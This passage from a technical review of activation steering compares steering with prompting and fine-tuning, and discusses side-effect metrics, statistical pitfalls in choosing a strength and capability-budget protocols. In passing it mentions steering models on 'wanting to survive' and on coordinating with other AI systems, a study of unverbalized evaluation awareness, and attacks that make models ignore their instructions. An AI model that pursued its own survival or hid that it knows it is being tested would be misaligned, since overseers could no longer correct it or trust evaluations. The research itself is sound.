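where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the learned direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical difference lies along the learned direction. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. For this vector A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. In simulations for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

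Averaging over shuffled vectors can hide their overlap with the learned vector, because positive and negative cosines cancel. In Raj's study, the shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, but the learned vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of theirs at only 72.5% of settings. It exceeded the same percentile for ordinary random vectors at 96% of settings.

Directions didn't have to be very similar to the learned vector to produce most of its effect. Across the 960 directions, those with a cosine similarity to the learned vector near 0.3 produced 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.5 produced 85%. These averages combine three families of directions that differ in other ways, and they come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

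### Why the verdicts are mixed

SteerCheck requires a vector to pass two tests against every family. The average effect passed against the first two families, with a corrected p-value of 0.009, but failed against the sign-randomized directions, with a p-value of 0.016. The four directions that outperformed the learned vector were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues keep the failure as the official result. They point out that this overlap alone doesn't invalidate the p-value, which depends on whether both orders within a pair were equally plausible. But the overlap does make the failure poor evidence that the labels were irrelevant.

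The other test uses the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest effect among 128 questions was −1.5, so at least seven moved the wrong way. The vector failed this test against all three families, but Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass it.

A vector for switching from English to French passed both tests in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for reducing toxic language passed both in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These results are fragile, since all three vector-model combinations no longer passed when the analysis allowed for a slight departure from the assumption about pair order.

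Results on new data were also uneven. With vectors built from fact-checking statements, the margin for the correct answer rose in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Gemma-3-27B, and accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three.

The clearest side effect came from a test that didn't depend on random vectors. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of them, so the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user rather than answer more accurately.

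A possible reason is that the wanted answer in the original examples always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so the vector may partly encode a preference for disagreement. Testing a random vector, or shuffling or reversing the learned one, doesn't reveal this.

Human ratings of written answers reversed the ranking of the models. In DeepSeek, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17.2 points when the user was wrong, without a clear loss when the user was right. Qwen was the only model to pass on both kinds of prompt when judged by answer scores, but the same rate rose by 1.6 points, which could be chance. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, and nearly all of them reached the limit.

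Luo and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate the answers from all the control directions. It rated 92.2% of DeepSeek's unsteered answers as good overall, compared with 85.9% for the learned vector and about 89 to 91% for typical control directions. These ratings suggest that the learned vector harmed the answers more than an equal disturbance did, but the judge agreed too poorly with the human raters to establish this.

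## Comparing interventions with prompting and fine-tuning

Experimenters need the unsteered model as a baseline to measure how much an intervention changes. To judge whether the intervention is worth using, they also need to compare it with the alternatives. Someone who wants a more polite model could instead ask for politeness in the prompt or fine-tune the model on polite answers. If one sentence in the prompt makes the model just as polite without lowering its exam accuracy, a steering vector that lowers accuracy by even two points is a poor choice.

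In one comparison, putting the request in the prompt preserved exam accuracy, while Auto Steer lowered it. In another, naming the target language in the prompt produced better translations than amplifying the neurons associated with that language.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices and adds them to the existing weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. One exception is *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which compares LoRA with SKOP, a method that steers the queries in a model's attention components. On Llama 3.1 8B, with small training sets, LoRA improved truthfulness less than SKOP did and lowered scores more on four other benchmarks.

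### Equal effects and trade-off curves

Suppose steering raises a target behaviour from 20% to 80% of answers and lowers accuracy by 8 points, while a prompt raises it to 30% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. The prompt does less harm but also produces much less of the target behaviour. If weaker steering reached 30% with a loss of only half a point, steering would be the better choice at that level.

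A fair comparison holds the target effect equal, or plots side effects against target effect at each intervention strength to give a trade-off curve. A prompt or a fine-tuned model usually has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. One setting dominates another if it has both a stronger target effect and smaller side effects.

Researchers can also hold the side effect equal and compare target effects. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this for three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They measured the average coherence of prompted answers, then repeatedly halved the range of possible steering strengths to search for the one that gave the same coherence. Finally, they interpolated between the two nearest results.

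The paper's own methods, S-PSR and A-PSR, learn to imitate a prompt. Each learns a steering direction and a small probe that sets the steering strength for each token. S-PSR does this at one layer and A-PSR at all layers. The table gives the judged trait strength, from 0 to 100, first at a coherence of 80 and then at the higher coherence that the prompt reaches.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
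|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| S-PSR | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| A-PSR | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

On the larger Llama model, S-PSR seems to beat the prompt when its answers are allowed to be less coherent (98.8 against 95.7), but it falls 21 points behind at equal coherence. A-PSR beats the prompt at equal coherence on all three models. Its leads of about one point on the Llama models could easily be chance, since there are only 20 test questions per trait, but its 12-point lead on Qwen is more convincing.

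A minimum quality threshold can also distort a comparison by excluding some traits from a method's average. Xenos and colleagues report each method's largest effect among the strengths that keep both fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. When they raised the threshold to 90, one method had no acceptable strength for one of five personality traits, so its average covered only the other four. Two other methods each lost the trait they had handled worst, so their averages went up.

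### AxBench and the harmonic mean

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark for comparing interventions with prompting and fine-tuning. A model must answer ordinary requests while working in an assigned concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts come from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, with 500 for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

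An LLM judge gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores 0 overall if it ignores a request for a pancake recipe.

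AxBench calculates the harmonic mean of each answer's component scores before averaging across answers. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2, 2 and another scores 0, 2, 2. Their overall scores are 2 and 0, with an average of 1. Averaging each component across answers first would give 1, 2 and 2, and an overall score of 1.5, which would hide the second answer's overall score of 0.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on five requests, and tested it on five others. They had a language model write the steering prompt for each concept. The table gives the average overall scores.

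| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

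Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best, followed by fine-tuning. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it does not change the model's weights, so it is also an intervention. Counted that way, an intervention came second, and LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model. The gap was large on the 9B model because prompting improved much more with model size than LoReFT did.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may partly explain the low scores for sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoder features can outperform simple baselines.

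Newer methods have caught up with prompting on this benchmark. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. On the layer-20 concepts, A-PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, outscoring the prompt on both. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, which moves the activation in several small learned steps, and reports scores of 1.015 and 1.113.

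An intervention can have a higher harmonic mean than prompting and still have larger side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte show that A-PSR's lead came from expressing the concept more strongly. On the 2B model, A-PSR scored higher than the prompt on concept (1.064 vs. 0.719) but lower on relevance (1.427 vs. 1.760) and slightly lower on fluency. The 9B model showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss of relevance.

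### SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a broader test suite than AxBench, which doesn't test whether a steered model can still do mathematics or refuse a harmful request. They used it to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Nineteen are interventions, including mean differences, rotations, sparse-autoencoder features, LoReFT, A-PSR and FLAS. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. A language model writes the first kind separately for each concept. The second is a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense.

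AxBench's concept score, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures the target effect. The table lists the eleven side-effect metrics. Yang and colleagues ran the more resource-intensive tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts, and trained and tested fully fine-tuned models on only 20.

| Metric | What it measures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the answer addresses the request | 500 |
| Fluency | Quality of the language | 500 |
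| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 500 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common falsehood | 500 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text doesn't settle the answer | 500 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the text does settle it | 500 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | 50 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems of the easiest level | 50 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 50 |
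| JailbreakBench, attacks | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 50 |
| JailbreakBench, refusals | Refusals of harmless requests | 50 |

Yang and colleagues put the metrics on one scale by dividing each loss by the metric's possible range, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. A drop in relevance from 1.8 to 1.4 becomes a loss of 0.20, and a drop in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50% becomes a loss of 0.10. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven scaled losses, with improvements counted as negative losses.

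### What SteerScope found

On both models, any intervention with a stronger target effect than the tailored prompt also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, for example, raised the concept score by 1.20 points over the unsteered 2B model, with a composite side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 points over the unsteered 9B model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Learned interventions generally did better than methods that take a direction straight from average activations or an autoencoder.

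In a separate test on 50 concepts, Yang and colleagues gave the models the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language. The table gives changes on the 0-to-2 scales for the 9B model, first in English and then averaged over the other four languages. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept.

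| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 / 1.13 | 0.39 / 0.59 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| FLAS | 1.15 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.31 |
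| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

In English, A-PSR's normalized losses were about 0.10 for relevance and 0.05 for fluency. If those figures are typical of all 500 concepts, the other nine metrics must have fallen by about 0.13 on average to give a composite loss of 0.12. Most of that loss would not show up in AxBench scores.

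The choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of intervention. The fixed prompt expressed the concept about as strongly as A-PSR but reduced relevance two and a half times as much. If it had been the only prompt in the study, A-PSR would have looked much better. The main result therefore applies only to one well-written prompt.

For most methods, the target effect carried over to the other languages, but the side effects often grew. On the 2B model, relevance loss was larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect, and fluency loss was larger for 9. Fine-tuning has the same weakness. LoRA's relevance loss on the 9B model rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in the other languages. FLAS was an exception on the 2B model because its target effect also weakened, with concept gain falling from 1.06 to 0.47.

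FLAS also looks weaker in this test than in *Beyond Steering Vector*. In English, FLAS raised the harmonic mean by 0.62 on the 2B model and 0.85 on the 9B model, while the tailored prompt raised it by 0.84 and 1.03. The two studies used different training data and concepts, which may explain the disagreement. A-PSR still outperformed the prompt on this measure.

That lead seems to depend on having enough training data. With 144 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the harmonic mean on the 9B model by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the tailored prompt, which needs no examples. In another test with only 24 examples, A-PSR's gain was 0.91, the prompt's was 1.06, and LoRA's was 0.09. The tests used different decoding settings, and Yang and colleagues didn't choose new strengths for the smaller training sets, so the drop in A-PSR's gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

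Several weak interventions on the 2B model raised MMLU accuracy as a side effect, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept interacts with the ability being tested. But as with other weak interventions, the reversal alone doesn't show that the concept's meaning was responsible.

### What a composite score can hide

If one metric falls by 0.55 and the other ten don't change, the composite is 0.55/11 = 0.05, the same as if all eleven fell by 0.05. In the first case, the model might have gone from answering 5% of harmful requests to answering 60%, which most developers would consider unacceptable.

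Gains can also cancel losses in a composite score. A model that stops refusing requests altogether will give more unsafe answers but refuse fewer harmless requests. If the unsafe answer rate rises by 0.3 and the refusal rate on harmless requests falls by 0.3, the composite score doesn't change.

Equal weights don't give every ability equal influence. A model that scores 60% on MMLU without steering can lose only about 0.35 in accuracy before it reaches chance, so a complete loss of exam knowledge would add 0.03 to the composite. A complete loss of fluency could add up to 0.09.

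Which methods rank best also depends on the metric. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each metric and calculated the correlations between the rankings. The correlations were mixed on the 2B model and generally stronger on the 9B model. The main exception was the metric for needless refusals, which correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics. One possible reason is that a badly disrupted model produces off-topic text instead of a refusal, and so scores well on that metric.

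To check whether their conclusion depended on equal weighting, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. They counted how often no other method, at any strength, dominated the tailored prompt.

| Kind of weights | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

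The result doesn't depend on weighting the metrics equally. But someone who cares about only one or two metrics is more likely to find an intervention that beats the prompt. Being undominated is also a modest standard. The setting with the highest concept score always meets it, however much damage it does, because no other setting has a stronger target effect. The prompt's position is more impressive because it combines a strong effect with small losses.

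### How far the result reaches

Both models in SteerScope come from the Gemma 2 family and are small by current standards. In AxBench, using the larger model improved prompting more than it improved the interventions. This suggests that the gap between them could widen further with size, but two sizes of one family aren't enough to establish a trend.

The choice of layer may have put some interventions at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model. On the 2B model in AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 and 0.509 at layer 20, and the mean-difference method scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. The lists of concepts differed between layers, but an earlier layer might well have given these methods better trade-off curves. This doesn't apply to A-PSR, which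 acts at every layer.

The choice of strength probably favoured the interventions. For the comparisons at a single strength, Yang and colleagues chose the one with the highest average harmonic mean on the same requests they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. The prompt still held its position relative to the interventions, even though it had only one setting and most of them had 14 possible strengths.

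The comparison also depends on the task. People rarely want an arbitrary concept worked into an unrelated answer, and doing it thoroughly is likely to make the answer less relevant. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested more practical targets on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Prompting did well at changing sentiment, making answers polite and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering had a stronger effect than prompting on refusing harmful requests and on giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already prefer boxed answers, so prompting for a box works, but prompting for plain text often fails because it has to override that preference.

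### Why a prompt may disturb the model less

Prompts also change a model's activations, but much more at some tokens than at others. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The largest differences tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait being steered. A fixed steering vector shifts activations equally at every token, including those where a prompt would barely change them.

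S-PSR varies the strength of its intervention across tokens. To test whether this matters, it was compared with a version that learns its direction in the same way but uses one strength for all tokens. At the same coherence as prompting, varying the strength raised the trait score from 57.4 to 66.8 on Llama 3B, from 50.1 to 74.7 on Llama 8B and from 48.8 to 60.9 on Qwen. When the methods acted at all layers, the difference was small and favoured the single strength on one model. Later layers may have corrected some of the unnecessary steering.

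Prompts also act only through the context, while most interventions keep changing the activations as the model generates text. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a prompt token. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole answer.

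One study steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without further steering. This often kept much of the target effect of steering every token while preserving more accuracy on MMLU-Pro or maths problems. It even influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Some of the side effects in other studies may therefore come from steering for longer than necessary.

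According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), steering almost always produces internal states that no prompt can produce exactly. This could be another reason why steering's side effects differ from a prompt's. But the proof doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a very similar state, and an unusual state isn't necessarily harmful.

### Where interventions have an advantage

An intervention's strength is adjustable, so a user can choose the tradeoff between effect and loss much more precisely than by rewording a prompt. An intervention may also be better when the user wants a very strong effect. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt on the 9B model, and its outputs stayed far more relevant than the fixed prompt's at about the same concept score.

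Some interventions also beat the tailored prompt on particular abilities, as Yang and colleagues found on the 9B model. A developer who cares mainly about one of those abilities could reasonably choose the intervention despite its larger composite loss.

Interventions are also promising for suppressing a concept. A user can write a message that gets a model to ignore its instructions, but the message can't turn off a change to the activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues report that their interventions kept suppressing concepts under attacks like this that made prompting fail.

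Steering and prompting can also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on instructions about format, such as avoiding commas. Combining S-PSR with prompting raised the models' compliance rates by 7 to 24 percentage points. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, while coherence fell by only 0.2 points out of 100. Mistral 7B gained the most, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell by 6 points.

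## Choosing a strength under a limit on losses and testing it on new data

Experimenters usually try several steering strengths and report the best one. If they choose it on the same questions they use for the final results, part of the reported success is luck. In a fair test, they choose the operating point (the layer and strength for final use) on one set of questions and measure its effects on another.

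### How choosing the best result flatters a method

Suppose an experimenter tries 16 strengths that all work equally well, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. Some scores will be too high by chance, and the highest is likely to be one of them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its average size for candidates whose true scores and measurement errors are independent and normally distributed:

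overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 16 equally good strengths, h² is zero, σ is 2 points, and the best score is too high by 2 × 1.77 = 3.5 points on average. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, h² is 0.5, σ is 2.8 and the overstatement is 2.5 points. Neighbouring strengths tend to get the same questions right by chance, which reduces the overstatement further.

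Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 new questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Each round reused the same questions, so a single comparison of steering strengths should distort the score less.

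*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap when searching for good prompts for MMLU-Pro questions in maths and law. Choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same questions gave accuracies 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, than choosing it on some questions and scoring it on the others. The paper also reports a gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points from a different reference score, but that reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, so the larger gap includes the best prompt's real advantage over the others.

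Steering results can also disappear on new data. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tried to make three models reason like Kantians or utilitarians. They counted an intervention as useful only if it raised the target score by a set amount, beat random vectors, reduced coherence and factual accuracy only slightly, and caused few extra refusals. Three interventions met this standard on the four situations used for development, but none met it on eight new ones.

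Keeping the selection and test data separate takes care when an experiment has several runs. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models against sycophancy and used half of the questions to choose the strength. They repeated the random split several times and used the most frequently selected strength in every run. As a result, 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each run had also been used to choose the strength in another run. They disclose this overlap but don't know how much it affected the results.

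Without spare data, a statistical correction can help. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resample a benchmark's tasks, pick the top-scoring model in each sample, and measure how far its score in that sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they subtract the average excess from the top model's published score. They checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top model's score across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The same method could work for choosing among steering strengths.

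### Setting a limit on the loss

The strength with the largest target effect may badly damage the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest maximising the target effect while limiting how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar rule with question-answering accuracy. The steering was meant to change how often a model showed a marker associated with treating a prompt as a test. For each steering direction and sign, the researchers tried 11 groups of layers at three strengths. They considered only settings that kept accuracy on 200 questions within 5 points of the unsteered model's 74.8%, and chose the one with the largest effect.

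A sample of 200 questions is too small to enforce a 5-point limit reliably. If steering changes 10% of the answers and the true loss is 7 points, the measured loss will still be 5 points or less about 18% of the time. With 33 settings to choose from, a harmful one could easily pass. A stricter rule accepts a setting only if the largest loss in the confidence interval is within the limit.

### A capability budget, step by step

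Raj built this stricter rule into a full protocol, published in November 2026. He applied it to contrastive activation addition in four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. The protocol has five steps:

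1. Build a vector at every layer from 204 to 900 pairs of examples, depending on the behaviour. Rescale the vectors so that all seven behaviours have the same vector length at any given layer.
2. Choose the layer using 68 to 300 separate validation examples of the behaviour. First test every layer at strengths of 1 and −1. Then test the nine layers around the most responsive one at strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
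3. Choose the strength at that layer by measuring accuracy on about 1,500 questions from each of three protected benchmarks. These are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage).
4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength.
5. Test the frozen setting on new examples of the behaviour and on another 1,172 to 1,500 questions from each benchmark. If it fails, the experimenter may not choose another.

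The rule for choosing the strength α in step 3 is

maximise G(α) subject to min Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

G is the gain in the target behaviour. Lₖ is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark k, calculated from paired answers to the same questions. The capability budget ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Because the rule uses the lowest of the three bounds, a gain on one benchmark can't offset a loss on another.

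The numbers in this example are invented. Each benchmark cell gives the measured change in accuracy, in points, followed by its lower bound.

| Strength | Gain in behaviour | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 / −1.0 | 0.0 / −0.9 | −0.3 / −1.1 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.8 / −1.9 | −0.5 / −1.6 | −1.2 / −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 14 | −1.5 / −2.8 | −1.1 / −2.4 | −2.3 / −3.7 |
| 2 | 17 | −3.0 / −4.6 | −2.4 / −4.0 | −4.1 / −5.8 |

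With a 3-point limit on losses, the rule selects a strength of 1. A strength of 1.5 has a larger effect and its measured losses are all below 3 points, but the rule excludes it because its lower bound on HellaSwag is −3.7. A 5-point limit would allow 1.5. A 1-point limit rules out every strength, even 0.5, so the model stays unsteered.

A frozen setting passes the final test if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and the losses on all three benchmarks stay within the budget. This test matters because the protocol checks several strengths without correcting for the number of attempts, so a harmful strength can pass step 3 by chance. Learn-Then-Test, a framework described in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), corrects for the number of settings tested.

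### How many settings survived

Seven behaviours in two directions and four models give 56 cases at each budget. The table shows how many received a nonzero strength and how many of those passed the final tests.

| Budget | Nonzero strength | Behaviour passed | Benchmarks passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

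Choosing the strength on validation data hardly inflated the behavioural gains. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average gain was 12.5 points on validation data and 12.4 on test data, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Chance had little influence on the choice because the protocol compared few strengths and many of them had large effects.

Survival rates count only the nonzero settings, so they don't show how often a tight budget ruled out steering. Of the 56 cases, 9 produced a surviving intervention with a 1-point budget, 40 with 3 points and 43 with 5 points. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival, with 8 of 14, and Qwen had the highest, with 12 of 14.

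The benchmark with the lowest bound also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models, so a budget based only on MMLU would have missed many of the losses that mattered.

### Why a one-point budget is hard to pass

A setting can fail a 1-point limit on losses even if it does no harm. Suppose steering changes 2% of a benchmark's answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is √(0.02/1500), or 0.37 points, and the lower end of a 95% interval is 0.72 points below the measured change. The setting therefore passes only if the measured change is −0.28 points or higher, which happens 78% of the time.

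The final ARC-Challenge test has only 1,172 questions, which lowers a harmless intervention's chance of passing to 68%. If the three test results are independent, a harmless intervention passes all three 41% of the time (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.68). If the limit on losses were 3 points, it would almost always pass all three.

This is close to the 37.5% that survived, but the 2% figure is illustrative, so the match doesn't show that the real losses were zero. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. Survival was probably also low because some settings had passed the first set of questions by luck. Under the same assumptions, about 2,800 questions per benchmark would let a harmless intervention pass all three tests 90% of the time.

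With a limit of 3 points, 11 of the 55 settings failed on the benchmarks, and sampling error is a weaker explanation for these failures. The protocol tends to choose strengths near the limit because stronger steering usually has a larger effect. A true loss of 2 points would often push the lower bound below −3.

### Whether the learned directions mattered

Raj also compared the 109 frozen settings with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors matched on KL divergence. The average behavioural gain was 12.4 points for the learned vectors and less than half a point for each kind of control.

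In 84% of cases, the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors with equal KL divergence. The result was weakest for Llama 3.1, where the learned vector beat the same percentile of the shuffled vectors in 53% of cases. Each setting had 20 control vectors of each kind, so the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest single result, and Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive.

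The controls make it unlikely that general disturbance explains the behavioural gains. They don't show whether it explains the accuracy losses, because only the target behaviour was measured with them.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

The budget limits losses only on the three benchmarks used to choose the strength, so Raj ran two other tests on the settings chosen at the 3-point budget. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points.

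The average GSM8K loss was more than three times the limit, but only 14 of the 56 individual cases had a confidence interval that supported a decrease. The test could have missed real losses in the other 42, because it had only 64 problems, each worth 1.6 points. If steering changed 20% of the answers and the true loss was 10 points, a test of this size would detect it less than half the time. The average is also less certain than it would be with 56 independent cases, because all of them used the same 64 problems.

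Losses on both tests tended to grow with relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the loss on text and 0.57 for GSM8K. A larger drop on GSM8K than on the protected benchmarks also fits the earlier argument about long outputs.

The target effect weakened on a new kind of question. Raj built new sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Steering worked in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and clearly in 9. Among the nine cases with a clear gain on the original kind of question, the median gain on the other kind was less than half as large.

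### From choosing answers to writing them

In all the protocol's behavioural tests, the model chooses between two answers. To test whether the effects carry over to free text, Raj had the models answer 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, again at the 3-point settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 without being shown which condition it came from. The table gives the averages over the four models.

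| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal worked, but steering towards it did not. Hallucination scores rose whichever way Raj steered, which is consistent with the intervention disrupting the answers in general. He did not check the judge against human ratings.

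Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from that model's comparison, so the scores above leave out the most obvious failures.

### FaithSteer-BENCH and its three tests

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, also fix a setting before the final tests, but they choose it differently. They try several strengths on calibration data and keep the one with the strongest target effect, without a limit on losses. They then apply three tests, which they call gates, at that strength:

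- For control, the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy on the target behaviour must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
- For preserved utility, average accuracy on RACE, MMLU, OpenBookQA and GLUE may fall by at most 2 points.
- For robustness, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value under each of six changes. These include adding a role or a conflicting instruction, translating the questions into Chinese and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

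The experiments cover six models, eight behaviours and four ways of making a vector, but the combined verdicts cover only refusal, with two methods on four models. In the next table, CAA stands for contrastive activation addition and ITI for Inference-Time Intervention. The last column shows the share of the target probability that remained under the most damaging change.

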